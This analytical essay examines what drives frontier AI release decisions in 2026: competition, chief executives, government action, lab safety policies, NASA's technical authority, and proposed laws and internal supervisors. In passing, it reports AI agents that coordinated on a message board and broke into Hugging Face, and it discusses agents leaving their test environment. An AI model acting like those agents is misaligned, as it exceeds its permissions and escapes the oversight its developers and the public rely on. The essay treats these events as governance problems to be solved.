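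The British institute also counts against Prediction 4, that procedures change sharply only after a visible failure, because no AI disaster preceded it. The American order followed Mythos, which alarmed officials because of its capabilities rather than any failure. Governments seem more willing than labs to act on a forecast, perhaps because creating a testing body costs them little and doesn't delay a product of their own.

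The European Union had a law but was not ready to apply it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The routines explanation fits the EU's delay well. European product-safety law normally sets broad requirements and leaves the technical details to standards organizations. Legislators gave the AI Act the same structure, and the standards were late. Companies had also lobbied hard for more time, which fits the bargaining explanation. The comparison with the American cases is limited, though, because the delayed duties apply to particular uses of AI, not to the release of a frontier model.

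China requires companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The government had already introduced such assessments for online services in 2018 and algorithm filings for systems that recommend content in 2022.

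This is the clearest of these cases for the routines explanation, and also fits Prediction 5. A regulator whose job was to control online content treated a chatbot as a source of online content, and its standards emphasize political answers. Bargaining affected the details. The regulator's first draft, in April 2023, was stricter than the final rules. Six other government bodies joined it in issuing those rules, which exempted models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. A rational-choice analyst would reply that China's leaders care above all about political control, so they would have wanted these rules whichever agency wrote them.

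### Did the president or rivalry with China decide?

The events of February 27 are good evidence for Krasner's view that the bargaining explanation understates a president's power. Trump acted before his defense secretary's deadline had passed. Agencies that had been content with Claude dropped it the same day, and none is known to have objected.

The president had much less control over what came next. His officials delayed the testing order for weeks, and his budget office was soon preparing to use a model from the company he had banned. This is consistent with Kohl's finding about inattentive or undecided presidents. Trump clearly wanted to punish Anthropic in February. But in May, he postponed a nearly finished order and then signed a similar one, which suggests he had no firm opinion about how the testing should work.

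Strategic rivalry is a stronger challenge to the bargaining explanation, because it can account for the government's apparently contradictory treatment of Anthropic. A country competing with China might want its own military to use the best models without restrictions and foreigners not to use them at all. On this view, Hegseth and Lutnick were pursuing the same goal, Hegseth by removing a limit on American power and Lutnick by keeping the technology from America's rivals.

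Rivalry with China explains the direction of these decisions better than their form. A government thinking only about China would probably not have cut its military off from a leading American supplier during a war, when it could have kept using Claude within the two limits until it found a replacement. It also wouldn't have needed to stop Canadians from using Fable 5. Commerce took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick could have defended the wider ban by arguing that Chinese users can disguise their location, but that argument hardly applies to those employees.

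## Do competition and the chief executive explain more?

The president's wishes and rivalry with China explain part of what the US government did with AI models in 2026, and labs have powerful leaders and competitors too. If a lab releases a model because competitors force it to or its chief executive wants to, its checklists and committees may matter much less than Predictions 2 to 7 suggest.

### Google after ChatGPT

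Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not turn it into a public chatbot. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's executives told staff that a chatbot's false answers could hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. Within weeks they were treating ChatGPT as an emergency. On February 6, 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard made a false claim about a space telescope in an early advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

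This case strongly supports Prediction 1, that a lab waits only while release would do it more harm than good. Google's leaders had explained their caution before they gave it up, Sundar Pichai was chief executive throughout, and chatbots did not become much safer in four months. But waiting had become much riskier for Google, because a rival's chatbot could now draw people away from its search engine.

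Competition explains less about how Google reviewed Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that staff who assessed the chatbot's risks had concluded it was not ready, and that their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. In both accounts, the result depended on who had the authority to decide, as Prediction 6 implies. Two years later, Google again used the word "experimental" to explain the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may have made a habit of using a label that had eased an emergency launch.

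### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Competition can also change a lab's written rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release, but only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, who runs a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up."

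OpenAI included the condition about stronger safeguards to avoid such a race, but that condition alone would do little to prevent one. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's score is 90. If a careless rival releases a similar model with a score of 40, OpenAI could drop to 41, and so could any other lab with the same clause. The most careless lab would then set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk is a better protection, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A fair argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, blocking that help in a second prevents less harm.

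On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause dangerous AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces that promise to the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

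The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company commits to some delays for "highly capable" models, but these delays depend on its competitors. "Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

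| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have one can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
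| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No specific commitment, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the most dangerous form of competition, a race with developers who lack strong protections. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced such a race, but thought one likely enough to prepare for.

These commitments also suggest that the labs may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if it knew the others would wait. Anthropic promises to wait if its rivals are careful. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab values the outcome at 10 if everyone waits, 8 if it races while its rivals wait, 4 if everyone races, and 0 if it waits alone. If *q* is the probability that its rivals wait, then waiting is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so the lab should wait when *q* is above two-thirds. If racing while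 the others wait were worth 12 instead, the lab would be in a prisoner's dilemma and should race whatever the value of *q*. The difference matters because labs in the first situation could slow down together if they could check on one another, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone would have to force them to.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, thinks that attributing the revision to competitive pressure oversimplifies it but "doesn't seem wrong". He adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. The revision also counts against Prediction 4, that procedures change sharply only after a visible failure. Anthropic sharply changed the conditions under which it had to stop, and it gave a forecast about competitors as its reason.

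### Could one lab slow down alone?

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted to slow down but doubted that any lab could do so first without falling behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace of AI development.

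On September 12, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Altman acknowledged a downside but thought the change worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

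Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize these leaders as saying that none of them could slow down alone. They add that investors will not let the companies slow down either, citing an estimate that Anthropic had agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power over eleven months. In his plan, Amodei committed Anthropic by itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same. Limits on the pace of progress would require companies to coordinate, which Amodei said was partly a legal problem because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on, so the companies would need the government's support. President Trump at first refused it, and Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quotes him calling the premise a "sick conspiracy".

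Anthropic then slowed down without an agreement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

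A second measure gives some idea of how much competition still mattered. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was therefore willing to wait alone for only about 16 to 23 percent as long as it would if everyone had to. Amodei describes the shorter wait as experimental, so competition may not explain the whole gap.

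Some critics doubted Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was about to sell shares after two profitable quarters. A company in the lead may benefit if everyone slows down, but it gives up part of its lead if it slows down alone, so Karpf's point casts more doubt on the September essay than on the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. This is evidence against the idea that investors forbid any slowdown, but it is weak because it covers only one morning's trading.

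Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Mowshowitz's view seems fair, given that in one year the company dropped its promise to pause, restricted its best model and then delayed the next one.

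### Did releases cluster in the autumn of 2026?

If labs rush to respond to each other's releases, those releases should come in clusters. The table lists major releases from September to November whose dates are known from the companies or from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Model |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| October 23 | Moonshot, a Chinese lab | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
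| October 28 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (date of its system card) |
| November 18 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon |

Three leading labs released models within ten days in November, but this could have happened by chance rather than because they were racing. If six releases fell on random days in these three months (91 days), at least three of them would land within some ten-day period more than a third of the time. The table leaves out several releases, including other Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a longer list would make a chance cluster even more likely.

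One autumn is too short to settle the question. Even if competition doubled the share of three-month periods with such a cluster, an analyst would need about ten periods, or two and a half years, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. By then the labs and their release schedules would have changed. A real cluster could also have another cause, such as a shared wish to launch before the holidays.

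Comparing planned release dates with actual ones would be a better test, because a lab that brings a launch forward after a rival's announcement is probably responding to it. Labs rarely publish their plans, though. OpenAI is known to have planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, but it cancelled that release because of test results.

### Krasner's case for the person in charge

Much of Krasner's 1972 argument about presidents also applies to chief executives. He argued that the officials a president appoints mostly share his values, and that the president decides whose advice he hears. Robert Kennedy, for example, took part in the missile crisis discussions because his brother wanted him there, not because his job entitled him to a place. On this view, the bargaining that Allison described takes place among people the president chose, under rules he can change.

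Krasner also thought Allison had started his explanation too late. President Kennedy began by ruling out both diplomacy and doing nothing, because neither interested him. Krasner considered this the most important decision of the crisis. After it, routines could affect only the choice between a blockade and an air strike. Krasner found that Allison had exaggerated some of the evidence for routines and rivalry. The CIA and the Air Force could be blamed for only five of the ten days of delay before the spy plane photographed the missiles, because an engine failure and bad weather caused the rest.

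Krasner's moral objection may matter even more for AI companies. If departments and procedures produce every decision, voters have no reason to punish the leader. Krasner observed that leaders may prefer to seem "ineffectual rather than evil". A company that attributes a bad release to a gap in its tests gets a similar benefit. Chief executives are not elected, but directors, courts and customers still need to know whom to hold responsible.

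Chief executives have some of the powers Krasner described. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and Altman returned to the job within days of his dismissal in 2023. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, but the board has to approve them.

Like Kohl, Krasner accepted that departments gain influence when a president is inattentive. He found Allison more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them.

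### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, comes closest to being a frontier lab run by one person. It launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, a day after an earlier version posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network, X. xAI had joined the same international pledge in Seoul as Google, but it launched Grok 4 without a model card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it. It published a card on August 20, which was 42 days after the launch, while Google had taken 22 days to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

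The missing card is weak evidence that Musk decided the matter. xAI was two years old and trying to catch up with larger rivals, so it may have had no established procedure for publishing one. Competition and immature routines explain the delay about as well as Musk's preferences do.

The scandal over sexualized images is better evidence. From late December 2025, users of X got Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. CNN reported in January that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator in the weeks before the scandal, and that three members of a small safety team had recently left. Former employees told The Verge in February that little remained of safety work at xAI. If these reports are accurate, staff knew what Musk wanted before the harm occurred, and the product matched his wishes. Other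 large labs also wanted users for their image generators but allowed far less of this, so competition alone is a poor explanation.

Musk's control had limits, however. In January, X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California were investigating. Prediction 7 ties a reversal to a change in people or powers, but Musk was still in charge. Prediction 1 explains the retreat instead, because the images had become much more damaging to the company.

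### Same pressure, different decisions

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic did not, although they face the same competitors. This suggests that competition doesn't explain everything. The difference could be due to the labs' leaders or to their rules.

But OpenAI has made very different decisions under the same chief executive. Altman led the company when it rushed the tests of GPT-4o in 2024 and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. He may have changed his mind, but that change would itself need explaining. The known reason for shelving GPT-6.1 was disappointing test results. Staff had built those tests and OpenAI had made some of them a condition of use, so other people's earlier work helped make cancelling an option for him.

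Krasner conceded that when time is short, a president may have to accept options he could otherwise have improved. Presidents face this pressure in rare events such as nuclear crises, but a lab creates it with every model if it sets launch dates before testing.

### Does competition set the date and the organization set the checks?

Competition might explain when a lab releases a model, while routines and bargaining might explain what the lab checks and whose objections count. The table applies this idea to six releases.

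| Release | Best explanation of the date | Best explanation of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Competition from ChatGPT | Managers' authority over the risk review |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Probably competition, since OpenAI launched it the day before Google's developer conference | A fixed deadline, which left a week for the main tests |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A series of regular updates | The usual checklist |
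| Grok 4, 2025 | Competition or Musk's choice | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | A government request | Existing company and government testing programs |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | A written threshold, which delayed the release | Categories in OpenAI's safety framework |

The second half of the idea does fairly well, since in five of the six cases procedures or authority explain the checks better than competition does. The first half fails in at least three cases, because a routine, a government request or a safety rule explains the date better.

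Competition may instead limit how long a lab is willing to wait. The known delays of 2026 lasted from about two weeks to about two months, shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading labs. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 for nine months when it had no close competitor. If a lab withheld its best model for six months while a rival sold an equivalent one, that would be strong evidence against such a limit.

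OpenAI and Anthropic both had competitors in mind when they changed what future release decisions would require, OpenAI through its clause about rivals and Anthropic through its revised policy. A committee that later follows such a rule exactly will appear to be acting from routine, even though competition influenced the rule.

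## Can changes in procedure or authority prevent risky releases?

A lab can change its own rules more easily than its competitors' behavior, but a new rule helps only if it addresses the cause of the problem. Giving another executive a veto would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because the testers had misgivings but no measurements to support them. A better test would not have settled the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which was about whether the model needed a review at all.

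| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds set in advance | Routines | Slowed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 |
| No release until the lab has shown that the model is safe | Routines | Led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 |
| A required place for expert doubt | Routines | OpenAI promised this in 2025, but doubt alone is not known to have stopped a launch |
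| Checks before internal use | Routines | OpenAI introduced a mandatory one with GPT-6 Astra |
| A veto for someone outside the product team | Bargaining | NASA has had one since the mid-2000s |
| A separate reporting line and budget | Bargaining | Also in use at NASA |
| Legal protection for dissent | Bargaining | In force in California since January 2026 |
| An outside body that can stop a release | Bargaining | Before Congress, though the Commerce Department improvised one in June 2026 |

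### Changes in procedure

Experts agreed on many of these procedures before labs had tried them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 people from AI labs, universities and nonprofits. Ninety-eight percent agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment and let outsiders audit their models, but about 14 percent opposed treating an update like a new model. Such a rule would have covered the flattering GPT-4o update.

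Thresholds have the best record so far, but they work only for dangers that someone has thought to measure. A lab could catch some of the others by counting how many expert testers have doubts about a model. As an invented example, suppose ten testers try each model, and each has a 5 percent chance of having doubts if the model is sound and a 30 percent chance if it has a serious fault. A single complaint would mean little, but a rule that delayed launch after two or more would delay about 85 percent of the faulty models and about 9 percent of the sound ones. This assumes that the testers write down their doubts before discussing them.

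Rules for internal use are newer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls OpenAI's alignment tests for Astra a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate". These tests would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents involved were still in training and testing. OpenAI's monitoring during training and testing is the more relevant reform.

### NASA after Columbia

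NASA has tried a veto and a separate reporting line long enough to show how they work. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard, after foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles before, and managers had come to accept it, as they had accepted damage to the booster joints before the Challenger accident.

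The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find safety staff deeply involved at every level of shuttle management, but they were not (*The Accident's Organizational Causes*, 2003). The safety offices also got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, paid for by NASA headquarters. Warwick quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under the proposed powers listed by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

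NASA first gave this authority to individual engineers, who held written warrants from the chief engineer and did not report to program managers. An engineer who disagreed with a manager about safety could take the dispute to headquarters. According to SpaceRef, the task group that checked NASA's preparations to fly again found that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. In 2006, after about a year, a new administrator moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centers.

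NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* describes the current arrangement, in which the power passes from the administrator down through the chief engineer and the center directors. The chiefs of safety and of health hold similar powers. These officials approve any waiver of their own requirements, but the program manager remains responsible for safety.

In 2017, NASA began reviewing whether its technical authority system still did what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had intended. The original proposal was to narrow the scope of the formal authority, but NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that the agency's leaders kept both its scope and its independent funding after hearing comments. They also ordered staff to clarify roles and explain how to take a dissenting opinion to a higher level, so some employees probably still did not know how 15 years after the accident.

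The shuttle's later safety record provides little evidence about whether the reform worked. Two of the first 113 flights ended in disaster, and the remaining 22 were safe. If the risk per flight had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been (111/113)<sup>22</sup>, or about 68 percent.

A harder test came in June 2024, when several thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and the capsule briefly lost control. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier, uncrewed flights. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that witnesses described yelling in meetings and a climate in which managers ignored dissent. Some participants berated safety engineers with their microphones muted. According to Aerospace America, NASA's wish to keep two companies able to fly its crews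 at times overrode technical concerns. Roberto, who had studied the Columbia accident, saw many of the same problems in the Starliner case (*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, 2026).

A veto is much less useful to someone who can't see the evidence. NASA had given itself little access to the information its engineers needed. It was buying a service from Boeing at a fixed price and supervised the work lightly, so it lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence. It did not even use its limited rights to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

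NASA also took 21 months to classify the Starliner flight as a serious mishap, although the cost was more than 100 times the threshold for that classification. The inspector general blamed ambiguous reporting rules, which fits the routines explanation. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, blamed concern for the program's reputation, which fits bargaining better. But NASA brought the capsule home empty and returned the astronauts on a SpaceX craft, so the people who doubted Starliner did not lose the most important argument.

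In February 2026, NASA's safety advisory panel listed four things that technical authority needs: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, 2026). NASA was short of resources. Budget cuts were set to reduce its staff to the smallest number since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

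An AI lab could copy the most useful part of NASA's technical authority system by letting someone outside the product team decide when to waive the safety framework. This would restrain a product manager in a hurry, but it would restrain a chief executive much less, because NASA's technical authority is independent of its programs but not of its administrator.

### What the states require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).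 The maximum fine for a first violation equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company covered, so bad publicity may deter a lab more than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. A lab that releases a model every few months will launch several between audits, so the audits may improve its procedures but will rarely stop a particular release.

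A reporting deadline helps only after a company has recognized an incident. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board seven or eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that delay.

The California and New York laws both cover internal use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in them. The laws do not define key terms, such as "extensively", that help determine when the rules on internal use apply. Developers send the states summaries of the risks every quarter, but the laws do not specify which changes to a model require an earlier update. The states receive these summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. About six weeks separated the first sighting of the message board from the break-in, so both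 could have happened between two summaries.

California also protects whistleblowers, which New York's law did not do when Kwon and Casper examined it in January 2026. This protection addresses internal bargaining because it lets employees warn the authorities without first giving up their jobs and their access to the models. But it applies only to "covered employees", and it can't help someone who sees a strange event and doesn't realize that it matters, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in May.

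### Three bills that would let the government block a model

Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

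Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a default of no release because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which she cosponsored in July, relied on audits, incident reports and uniform national rules meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A power to block models without binding standards would give whoever held it a great deal of discretion. The Commerce Department's treatment of Claude Fable 5 showed that such an official can act very quickly and use a tool poorly suited to the purpose.

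The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so it is the most likely to cover models that companies never release. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

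A regulator that must approve releases also needs enough staff to test the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed federal framework, argues that an approval requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. It counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released six major models a year and each model took a team four weeks to test, the center would need at least three teams. It would need more when releases came close together, as three did in November 2026. Without enough staff, a regulator would have to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones after hasty testing.

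### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures in *Who Can Say No?* that a lab could begin without a new law. The simplest is to name the person who owns each important decision. Before acting on a decision, the lab would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, and whether anyone could still undo it. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, while the challengers' names would stay confidential. The record would also identify anyone who had overridden a warning. In its announcements about Astra, by contrast, OpenAI says only that "we" decided.

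A named owner of a release decision may become too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the owner by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, regardless of how the decision turned out.

Their second measure is a supervisor inside each lab who could stop very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents leaving their test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and all participating labs would pay into a common fund for the supervisors' teams. The proposal is modelled on bank supervision, which can fail. The Swiss regulator, for example, had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

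The third measure is to publish how long the lab took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team needed to check it. If a lab builds a model every 8 weeks and a full review takes 12, then after 24 weeks the lab has built three models and the reviewers have finished checking two. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt". Because a long review can still be a bad one, they want labs to state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step.

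A lab could publish its decision owners and the two times on its own. The supervisor's power to stop work would require a contract that takes effect only once enough labs have signed. Nobody has tried all these measures together at a frontier lab. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. They acknowledge that a lab facing a very costly stop could withdraw from the contract, so lasting supervision would need a law.

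### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access. OpenAI has begun to keep its promise with the first phase it announced in November, but this is not yet permanent access. Anthropic's promise should likewise be judged by who the evaluators are, when they started, and what they may see and publish.

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a bank supervisor has three things missing from Anthropic's plan: pay that does not depend on the bank, a known series of escalating responses, and the power to act. In October, they found no lab that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Evaluators with access can still solve part of the problem. They may notice a danger that the lab's own procedures miss, and a lab would find it harder to ignore a warning that they could publish. But access alone won't stop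 a chief executive who has heard the warning and wants to launch anyway.

### How labs could get around the remedies

People can complete a checklist without thinking about it. NASA and Boeing investigated Starliner's early failures, as their procedures required, but Isaacman said the investigations often stopped before finding the direct cause. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask a lab how many decisions it had changed after a challenge, and whether anyone had ever used or tested its power to stop. A lab that changed nothing after 50 reviews might have excellent models, but it would have to explain what the reviews achieved.

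A veto can also lead a lab to act where the veto does not apply. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" while offering it to everyone. A strict rule about releases would give a lab a reason to keep its best model for internal use, for which the California and New York laws mainly require summaries. Any rule that blocks releases therefore needs a matching rule for models used inside the lab.

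If only one lab has to wait, customers may get the same capability from a less careful lab. Laws that cover every large developer reduce this problem, which may be partly why OpenAI now supports all three state laws and mandatory federal rules. But they do not remove it. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to approach today's frontier. A delay can still be useful if people use it to repair systems the next model could attack, as selected organizations did with Claude Mythos Preview.
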